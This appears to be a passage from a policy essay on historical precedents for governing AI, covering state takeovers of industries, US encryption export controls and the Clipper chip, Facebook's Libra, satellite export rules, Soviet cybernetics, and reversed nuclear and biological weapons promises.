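- **1813 and 1833:** Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India, and later ended its trading altogether. It now had shareholders and an army but no business except government.
- **1858:** After Indian soldiers in the company's own army had rebelled, Parliament transferred its territories and forces to the Crown.

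This is close to the order of inspecting, steering, restricting and taking over that Cheng and Katzke would expect, but it took 85 years. One reason is that the company was useful and had friends in Parliament, where many members owned its shares. A bolder bill of 1783 would have put the company under commissioners named by Parliament. The bill passed the Commons, but King George III turned the Lords against it and dismissed the government. Another reason is that the company's army was far away and a much greater threat to Indian rulers than to London. American AI companies, by contrast, operate within reach of the government that would have to restrain them.

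The Crown finally took over when the company lost control of its own soldiers. That loss of control is closer to the danger of an escaped AI system than to that of a company defying the state. The Crown also raised the share of British troops, because it did not assume that new ownership would make the army loyal. The shareholders kept receiving dividends until the 1870s.

### What set the takeovers off

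| Case | Who built it | What triggered the takeover | How long it lasted | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, United States | The government and its contractors | The bomb and the start of the Cold War | 8 years for reactors, 18 for fuel, 52 for enrichment; weapons are still closed | Fear of falling behind other countries; cost |
| Radio, United States | Private companies and amateurs | Entry into the First World War | Nearly 3 years | Peace; Congress refused the Navy a monopoly |
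| Telephone and telegraph, United States | Private companies | A threatened strike in wartime | 1 year | Peace; unpopular rates and a strike |
| British territories in India | The East India Company | A bailout in 1773, then a rebellion in 1857 | Control tightened for 85 years before the full takeover | The Crown never handed them back to the company |

In these cases, governments stepped in after a war, a strike, a bankruptcy or a rebellion, not because a company was about to overpower them. The best-known takeovers are therefore not examples of Thompson's mechanism, but they don't refute his argument, which concerns a kind of private power that hardly ever existed.

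Grogan's weaker claim is consistent with all four cases. His stronger claim does not fit them well, because the US government twice handed back a privately built industry within three years and later let companies into an industry it had built itself. Radio stations and reactors did still need federal licences, as Grogan could reply, but a company working under a licence is much closer to what the private-ownership view predicts than to a takeover.

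### The cases people remember

Writers who look for precedents tend to find takeovers, because a seizure leaves behind statutes, lawsuits and owners' complaints, while a decision to leave an industry alone leaves very little. In a hypothetical example, 40 technologies have changed the power of states and governments took over 8 of them, but historians remember 6 of those 8 and only 4 of the other 32. Takeovers then make up 6 of the 10 remembered cases, so a reader would put the rate at 60 per cent when it was really 20 per cent. The same error could easily affect a list like Grogan's.

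His list leaves out some obvious candidates. Aircraft changed warfare at least as much as radio did, and most American aircraft manufacturers stayed private through two world wars. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that the first chip makers produced, but it did not take over the companies. Private satellites now photograph troop movements that once only the superpowers' spy agencies could see, and the US government licenses the companies that own them. All three industries accepted government orders, rules or both, so they fit the weaker claim and count against the stronger one.

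The bias can also run the other way, since some takeovers are secret. A 1951 law lets the US government forbid inventors to publish or patent inventions that might harm national security. Several thousand of these orders are in force, and few people ever hear of them. To estimate how often governments take over a technology, a researcher would have to choose technologies by their importance, without looking at what happened to them, and then count the takeovers. Nobody in the debate over AI seems to have done this, so "every" is much too strong for the evidence.

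### An industry that the state did not build

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and that non-state actors play a large part in developing it. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which policies would fail for AI.

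The difference between atomic energy and AI that matters most for ownership is that atomic energy began inside the state. By 1946 the US government already owned the bomb plants, nearly all the material and most of the secrets. Companies such as DuPont had built and run the plants as its contractors. The Atomic Energy Act therefore mostly kept competitors out of an industry the government already owned, and compensating a few patent holders was cheap. Congress could not do the same with AI without taking models and data centres from their owners.

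Grogan tries to narrow this gap by treating AI as a public investment too, tracing its origins to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and decades of government grants. The workshop is a poor example, since the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it and the Pentagon's research agency did not exist until 1958. Government money did matter later, but paying for research decades ago does not give the government a copy of today's models or the people who know how to train the next ones.

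Even a project that a government runs from the start can leak. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and that a secret AI project would probably lose its key ideas at a similar rate. This weakens one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government takeover, though model weights might be easier to guard than ideas.

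The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also relied on the fact that plutonium cannot be copied. The Atomic Energy Commission could lend it to a hospital or laboratory in amounts too small for a bomb and recall it if the borrower broke the rules. Advanced chips are harder to copy than model weights, so a law modelled on the 1946 Act would work better for large data centres than for the models that run in them.

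## Technologies that governments blocked and later allowed

Software is much harder to restrict than plutonium because anyone can copy it. The US government learned this with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments once had nearly all the expertise in encryption, but in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers write to each other secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. By the 1990s companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products.

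### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996, the US government classed encryption products as munitions. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The department refused most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about a trillion, and a determined government could try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find.

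The limit was meant to keep foreign messages readable for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications abroad. It also weakened security at home, because many companies found it too expensive to make two versions of a product and sold the weaker one everywhere. The FBI was more worried about criminals inside the country. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for a ban on any encryption that police could not read immediately.

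### The Clipper chip

President Clinton tried a compromise in April 1993, the Clipper chip. Government engineers had designed it to encrypt telephone calls more strongly than most commercial products did, while letting police listen with a warrant. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the scheme voluntary. The administration did not propose to ban other encryption, but it also did not accept that Americans had a right to an unbreakable product.

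The chip relied on key escrow, in which somebody else keeps a copy of the user's key. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, set out the procedure:

1. Two telephones agree on a temporary key, *K*, and use it to encrypt the call.
2. The chip encrypts *K* with its own permanent key, *U*, and adds its serial number, *N*. It then encrypts all of this with a key that every Clipper chip shares, and sends the result along with the call.
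3. Police who have tapped the line open the outer layer with the shared key and read *N*.
4. They take a warrant for that serial number to two separate agencies, each of which holds half of the information needed to work out *U*.
5. They combine the halves to get *U*, use it to recover *K*, and decrypt the call.

The halves, *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, are strings of ones and zeros as long as *U*. *U* has a one wherever the two halves differ and a zero wherever they match, so either half alone is useless. This protected callers from one corrupt official, but not from a government that misused both halves. Since *U* never changed, police who had it could decrypt every call made with that chip.

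Kehl and colleagues report that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll, and that only two of the 320 comments sent to the government's standards agency were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code that the government held the keys to. Also in 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the police access and still encrypt their calls.

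Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the chip's death blow. Jarvis and Martin think it mattered less, because the government kept promoting key escrow until 1997. These accounts are compatible because Blaze found a flaw in one device, and officials still hoped a different design would work.

### Concessions with conditions

In later versions, private firms could hold the keys, and the government offered easier exports to companies that cooperated. It called this "key recovery," reasoning that customers would want a spare key in case they lost their own.

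| Period | What companies could generally export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1996 changes | Keys of up to 40 bits | Regulation as munitions |
| From the 1996 changes | Keys of up to 56 bits, for two years | A government review, and a promise to build key recovery |
| From September 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits | No promise of key recovery |
| From January 2000 | Keys of any length, to non-government users | No sales to states on the terrorism list |

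On 15 November 1996, Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. His memorandum on the change (White House, 1996) cites widespread civilian use and the market's importance to the economy. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), declared that exports could harm national security even when foreigners sold similar products. He thus did not concede the industry's main argument, that foreign competition made a ban pointless. The commerce secretary could consider foreign supply but did not have to. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a vote on export licences. Under the memorandum, officials were also to return encryption to the munitions list if a new export law proved too weak to control it.

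More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though it is unclear how many meant to deliver it. The plan also needed support from other countries, because few foreign customers would buy a product that the US government could unlock. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. The administration gave up on the policy around the end of that year.

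In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop nearly all the export limits on encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect the following January. USIA (2000), the government's information agency, reported that exports to seven countries on the terrorism list, including Iran and North Korea, were still banned. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff.

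### Why Washington gave way

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought the best-known court case. He sued in 1995 because the government would not let him freely publish a program that used a hash function, a legally exportable tool for checking whether data has changed, to encrypt messages. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that computer source code is speech. In August 1997 she found the Commerce Department's rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, but she soon suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

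An appeals panel upheld the ruling for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules on exporting encryption gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression. Four months later the White House announced that it would lift the limits, and two weeks after that the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). Bernstein had been winning, but no final judgment forced the government to act, and a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar claim in 1996.

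Jarvis and Martin asked 11 participants in the debate why key escrow ended. Most blamed the industry's fear of losing foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's encryption committee, said that its briefings to the President never treated the court cases as important. Richard George of the NSA disagreed and thought the courts were the main cause. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and some participants had reputations to defend. The interviews also concern a policy that ended in 1997, before the appeals court ruled, so they can't show whether fear of losing in court influenced the 1999 decision.

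By then the administration also faced pressure from Congress. More than half of House members sponsored a bill to relax export controls, and if it had passed, officials would have lost the chance to relax them on their own terms.

In 1993, a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption in nearly 70 countries, with products of comparable quality. One study estimated that the controls could cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, thought nobody had examined such claims closely. He suggested that products with key escrow might have sold abroad if, for instance, Turkish authorities had held the keys for those sold in Turkey.

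Foreign supply and commercial pressure were a single cause. The companies' complaint worked because customers could buy encryption elsewhere. But foreign products had existed for years before the US government gave way, and it took well-connected companies to make them politically important. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, also made a security argument. He thought that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy American products than foreign ones the US government knew nothing about.

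The NSA kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that its former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret programme to break or weaken commercial encryption. A British document from 2010 traced the programme back about a decade. Jarvis and Martin suggest that officials invested more in covert access because they had lost the public argument. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

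The old rule also weakened security after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make some Apple and Android devices fall back on the weak encryption keys once designed for export, then crack those keys within hours.

### Facebook's Libra

A government can also block one version of a technology and later license another. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that its more than two billion users could send to one another by phone. An association in Geneva, whose members included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, would back each coin with bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies. Coins backed this way to hold a steady value are called stablecoins.

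Finance ministries and central banks objected almost immediately to Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency. They worried about money laundering, privacy, financial stability and their own power. If people in a country with a weak currency moved their savings into Libra, its central bank would lose much of its influence over the economy. If users all tried to cash out at once, the Libra Association might have to sell its reserves quickly and spread the panic to other markets. France and Germany declared that no private body could claim monetary power, which they considered part of national sovereignty. Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that Facebook would have to resolve these concerns before the project could go ahead.

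American officials stopped Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, without a new law. In October 2019 two Democratic senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they took part, regulators might scrutinize the rest of their payments business more closely. PayPal had already left, and the three companies withdrew within days.

The association then made large concessions. In April 2020 it made single-currency coins the centre of its plan, strengthened its checks on users, and dropped its intention to let anyone help run the network. It renamed itself Diem, moved to the United States and found a regulated bank, Silvergate, to issue a dollar coin. Its chief executive said federal regulators had still made it clear that the project could not proceed, and in January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate for about $180 million in cash and shares. David Marcus, who had led the work at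 Facebook, later claimed that the treasury secretary had told Powell that approval would be political suicide. Marcus has an obvious interest in blaming politics, but his account would explain why the concessions had so little effect.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which lets private companies issue dollar stablecoins under licence. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar safe assets for every dollar of coins. They can't pay interest to holders, and they must be able to freeze coins under a lawful order. A listed company whose main business is not finance, such as Facebook's parent company, would also need the unanimous approval of a committee of senior regulators.

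The US government therefore secured its terms before it licensed the industry, and it never gave in to Facebook. But the terms do not fully explain why it blocked Diem and later allowed other stablecoins, since Diem had offered to accept many of them. Other stablecoins had grown throughout the dispute, mostly among cryptocurrency traders, without meeting the same resistance. The government had also gained a reason to support them, because their issuers buy large amounts of Treasury debt. Trump favoured the industry, in which his family had a business interest. Facebook's size seems to have been the main problem, as Ant Group's was in China, and in both cases officials acted before the launch.

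### Satellites and the Chinese launches

The US government loosened its rules on commercial satellites, tightened them and then loosened them again. The satellites mostly carried telephone calls and television, but a rocket that can put one into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. In the 1990s American manufacturers wanted to launch their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. Presidents Bush and Clinton moved export licensing for commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in two steps, in 1992 and 1996.

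In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed just after lift-off, destroying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese account of the accident, and Loral sent China a copy of their report without a licence. A House committee concluded that such help could make Chinese missiles more reliable. The licensing violation became a scandal because Loral's chairman was also one of the largest donors to President Clinton's party, although nobody proved that his money had influenced policy.

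Congress returned export controls on satellites and their parts to the State Department, effective March 1999. Foreign manufacturers then needed American permission to launch a satellite containing even minor American parts. Some European companies began to avoid American parts, and Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites that were free of the American munitions rules and that China could launch.

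American manufacturers' share of the world market fell from very roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to less than half in the following decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for them, estimated in 2012 that the change had cost them $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 US government survey, companies reported losing an average of about $590 million a year in foreign sales because of export controls. The two figures cover different years and measure different things, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

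Critics of these estimates point out that the collapse of the telecommunications boom after 2000 cut orders everywhere. Buyers order only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market share substantially. European companies were also improving with their governments' support. The European satellites supposedly built without American parts are doubtful evidence too, because an American supplier had sold Thales controlled components as unrestricted ones. Thales dropped that product line in 2013, after this emerged.

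The controls probably did some damage, but less than the industry claimed. In 2012 the State and Defense departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. Congress agreed, and the new rules took effect in 2014. They still barred exports to China, the country that had caused the scandal, but the government had decided that the policy did not justify so much trouble for allied customers.

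The satellite rule lasted 15 years partly because Congress had written it into law, so the President could not change it until Congress passed another law. By contrast, Clinton had been able to relax the encryption rules on his own authority.

### Soviet computing

Soviet scientists also got a ban on cybernetics reversed, though they had few of the options American companies had, such as lobbying, suing and warning of business lost to foreigners. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, studies how machines, animals and organisations use information to control themselves. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked it as a capitalist pseudoscience, and a philosophical dictionary of 1954 repeated the charge. By 1961 the Communist Party had endorsed it in its official programme.

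The Soviet state had never stopped building computers, because the armed forces needed them for nuclear and missile work. *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes the conflicting demands this placed on Soviet scientists, who were supposed to denounce Western ideas and overtake Western technology at the same time. After Stalin died in 1953, military researchers such as Anatoly Kitov argued openly that the country could not risk ignoring cybernetics, and in 1955 a leading philosophy journal published their defence of it. Their best argument was rivalry with the West, but that rivalry had existed under Stalin too, so his death probably explains why the argument began to succeed.

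Approval of the science did not extend to every use scientists proposed. In 1959 Kitov proposed that civilian planners share the military's computer network, and the army dismissed him from his post. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, spent the 1960s developing a larger plan called OGAS. It would have connected a main computing centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would have seen the whole economy at once, instead of waiting for reports that each ministry had an interest in distorting.

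The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. According to Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the party leader and the prime minister were both absent, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, led the opposition. He feared that the network would shift power from his ministry to its rival, the Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo approved computers for individual factories but did not fully fund the network meant to connect them. Ministries then built separate systems that often could not exchange data.

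Peters blames this competition between ministries more than poor technology or ideology. Cost is a simpler explanation, though not a complete one. Glushkov himself expected OGAS to cost more than the Soviet space and nuclear programmes together, but the separate systems were expensive too, and they left each ministry in charge of its own information. Soviet computers were also unreliable, and better data probably would not have made central planning work.

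The Soviet leadership rejected the national computer network a year after the Pentagon's research agency had connected its first computers, so it was falling behind its main rival. Competition with the West had made cybernetics respectable, but it did not persuade the ministries to give up control over their own data.

### Ming ships and Japanese guns

Technology writers often cite two much older cases, but historians dispute the popular version of both. Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming emperors sent Admiral Zheng He on seven voyages, reaching as far as East Africa, with some of the largest fleets in the world. The voyages then stopped, supposedly because officials had turned against ocean travel.

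Many historians see the Ming voyages as an expensive diplomatic programme that lost its sponsor. The fleets had gone to display the emperor's power and collect tribute, and the court later needed money to defend its northern frontier against the Mongols. The Ming ban on private overseas trade was a separate policy that dated from the 1370s, before the first voyage, and smugglers evaded it for generations. In 1567 the government partly lifted the ban and began to license and tax merchants at a port in Fujian. This is a better example of a reversal than the end of the voyages. It resembles the later history of encryption, because in both cases officials allowed something they had failed to stop.

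The story that Japan gave up guns comes mainly from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in great numbers. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, guns largely disappeared from war, and Perrin argued that Japan had deliberately gone back to the sword.

Later historians, among them David Howell, found that Japan had kept plenty of guns, which villagers used to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The government restricted who could make and own guns, but warriors also had less use for them because the country was at peace for more than two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords rearmed quickly. The case shows that a government can limit a weapon when it has defeated its rivals at home and faces no serious threat from abroad. Neither the United States nor China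 is in that position today.

### What carries over to AI

Encryption, satellites and cybernetics all became harder to restrict once a rival had them or could supply them. Restrictions can even help create such a rival. In 1998, an advisory committee told the US government that its controls had encouraged encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Israel and elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski find the same effect in satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system despite being an ally. If the United States often cut foreigners off from American AI, they would have a similar reason to pay for alternatives.

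Those alternatives would take longer to build. One programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released a strong encryption program to the public in 1991, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which the United States also restricts. Chinese models with published weights are the closest equivalent to the foreign encryption products of the 1990s. Once a developer releases weights, a government has as little chance of recalling them as it had of recalling Zimmermann's program. But while the weights stay on a company's servers, the government can order the company to stop serving customers, as it did with Fable 5, and it had no such control over Zimmermann's program.

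The courts might also treat AI differently. In his 1996 order, Clinton claimed that the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, not because of any information it conveyed. That argument looks stronger for a model's weights than it did for Bernstein's source code, which he had written himself and other scientists could read. Nobody writes weights by hand, and hardly anyone can interpret them.

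Foreign supply is also a weaker reason to lift a ban if the danger is that AI escapes human control. Once criminals and foreign armies had good encryption, further American sales did the NSA little harm. But each additional dangerous AI project can add to the risk. If a foreign project and a domestic one each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent. A government that could not stop the foreign project would therefore still have a reason to stop the domestic one.

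The stablecoin law shows how a government can allow a technology it had blocked once it has conditions it can enforce. Auditors can count a company's reserves, and regulators can test whether it can freeze a coin. Governments could impose some checkable conditions on AI developers too, such as securing model weights or admitting inspectors. But nobody has a reliable test of whether people could control a superintelligence, so a government that had banned one for fear of losing control would not know what to require before allowing it.

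## Promises between states about strategic technology that were reversed

When the US government restricted encryption and satellites, the companies that lost business could sue or lobby. A foreign government has to rely more on the other side's record of keeping promises. Past promises about weapons are the closest evidence of whether the US or China would keep a promise to limit AI.

### Britain and the American bomb

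By 1941 scientists in Britain had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, but only the United States could afford to build one during the war. In August 1943 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, secretly signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) to pool their work. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give others information about it without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange everything they knew, but sharing the designs of large plants would need separate arrangements.

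In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and his officials could not find his copy of the agreement. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

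In November 1945 President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, summarises the argument. Attlee wanted help with reactors for making plutonium, and pointed out Britain had given up its own projects at home during the war. Truman replied that he had promised only basic science. American negotiators thought plutonium reactors in Britain would be too exposed in another war. They also feared that a new agreement, which they would have to register with the United Nations, might upset the talks there on international control of atomic energy.

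Congress ended the argument in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, whose secrecy rules also applied to allies. Churchill later blamed the Act on the secrecy of his own agreement. In 1952 he showed the agreement to Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, who told him that there would have been no Act if Congress had seen it. Churchill repeated this to Parliament in April 1954 (Hansard, 1954). Attlee answered that he could not have known that Truman's officials had kept the agreement from Congress.

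McMahon had said publicly that nobody told his committee about the agreements, so Churchill probably reported him fairly. But McMahon may have overestimated how well his colleagues would have received them. When a congressional committee learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that it gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Congress also had reasons for secrecy in 1946, including the discovery that a British scientist had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada.

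The British government had already begun to prepare for a break. According to a British Academy chronology, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, more than seven months before the Act. In October 1946 two economic ministers argued that the country could not afford a separate uranium enrichment plant, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them because he wanted a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". A small group of ministers formally approved work on a British bomb on 8 January 1947. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) notes that the ministers responsible for spending were absent. The British programme therefore predated the Act, which removed the cheaper alternative of relying on American help.

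Britain still had some leverage because it received half of the new uranium ore under an arrangement of July 1946, and the American programme was running short of ore. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser one. The United States got most of the ore and freed itself of the British veto. In return, Britain got technical exchanges in nine areas, though Arneson admits the Americans interpreted these more narrowly than the British wanted.

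Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress relaxed the law, and the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that restored cooperation on nuclear weapons. By then Britain had something to offer, and the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 had made American leaders more interested in allied science.

Some British officials did not think the United States had broken its word. MacArthur, in *Points which UK May Raise at Bermuda regarding Atomic Energy Questions*, recorded a private talk with the British ambassador, Roger Makins, shortly before a summit in 1953. Makins thought that wartime agreements obviously lasted only as long as the war, although Churchill was still bitter. This is a fair reading of the Quebec Agreement, whose stated purpose was safety "in the present War", but not of the Hyde Park memorandum,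 which explicitly covered the years after Japan's defeat. However, the memorandum was a private understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill, and neither was in office by the time Congress acted.

### Soviet help for China's bomb

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build a complete atomic industry. It would supply a teaching model of a bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to explain why. That June, when rivals in the Soviet Communist Party tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev as leader, China's leader, Mao Zedong, quickly backed him. Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev approved the aid to repay Mao. The timing fits that explanation, but the motive is their inference.

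On 20 June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote to China that they would not send the sample bomb for the time being. They explained that they were close to a ban on nuclear tests in talks with the United States and Britain in Geneva, and that Western governments might abandon the talks if they learned that China had received a bomb (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center, translated from the Chinese copy). They added that China would need at least two years to produce its own bomb material, so it could manage without the design until then. They also promised to defend every socialist country with Soviet weapons.

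Shen and Xia think Khrushchev had other reasons. In 1958 China had shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting him, and he began to fear that Mao was too reckless to have nuclear weapons. The Chinese had also recovered an unexploded American missile, and when they handed it over after a delay, a crucial part of its guidance system was missing. By then Khrushchev had also secured his position at home and no longer needed Mao as much. All Soviet nuclear advisers had left China by August 1960.

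China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and named the device 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. The Chinese government accused Moscow of tearing up the 1957 agreement, and Chinese histories still emphasise what the country achieved alone after the break. Clemens warned in *Moscow and Arms Control* (1965) that both governments exaggerated in this quarrel.

The Chinese account is partly right. The withdrawal of aid delayed many projects, and Chinese engineers had to solve the remaining problems themselves. But Soviet specialists had already helped to design the main plants and train the staff. In the two and a half years that the chief Soviet adviser spent in China, the staff of the country's main institute for atomic research grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 people. The Chinese were also prepared to rely on themselves before the Soviet letter. In October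 1956 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the missile programme, told colleagues that they would continue "with or without the Soviet aid". Shen and Xia conclude that the break slowed China but may have strengthened Mao's resolve to have an independent bomb.

In both alliances, the weaker ally had already given its help and could not withdraw it when the stronger one stopped cooperating. British scientists had worked on the American project, and Mao had given Khrushchev his support. The United States and the Soviet Union both cited arms control talks with their rivals as a reason for withholding help from an ally. Britain and China each built their own bomb within about six years of being cut off.

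### The test moratorium

The test-ban talks for which Khrushchev disappointed Mao opened on 31 October 1958 but did not produce a permanent ban. The United States and Britain stopped testing the day the talks opened. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped too. The three countries signed no treaty, and there were no inspections. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did.

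In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it did so on 1 September. It blamed Western threats and France's tests since February 1960. Two months later it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion and atmospheric tests the following April. President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet government had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating, and he vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

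The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, ending a moratorium it had observed with the United States and Britain since 1958. The United States had already reserved the right to resume, and France, an American ally, had tested during the moratorium, so the Soviet decision was not a simple betrayal. The moratorium still gave an advantage to whichever side secretly prepared while the other let its test sites run down. A company or state that paused AI training could gain a similar advantage by secretly improving its methods and stockpiling chips.

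In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, which instruments could not yet reliably detect, as the Soviet letter to China had admitted. China refused to join, and The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up* quotes a report that Beijing accused Moscow of betrayal for withholding nuclear information from it since 1959.

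### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stocks and in April 1972 signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

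The Soviet Union signed on the same day and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise, developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got firm evidence of the wider programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

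Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, Nixon had no way to prove otherwise. But American officials did not restart their own weapons programme when they began to suspect the Soviet Union. They accused it publicly, spent more on defences and, after Pasechnik's defection, pressed its leaders in private. The United States had given up weapons it did not much want, so a Soviet violation gave it little reason to rebuild them.

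Max Tegmark expects governments to ban superintelligence at home before they have a treaty. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons shows that a government can give up a weapon on its own if it sees little use for it. The Soviet programme shows that a rival may instead see an opportunity.

A state can also leave a treaty openly. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, after giving the required notice, so that it could build missile defences.

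### A promise nobody made

The most ambitious nuclear promise, the Baruch Plan, never came into force. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had once the controls were working.

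The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and, within three months, destroy existing weapons, which only the United States had. They would then discuss controls.

Each side had good reason to reject the order of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb, which they were. On 30 December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet agreement, so it went no further.

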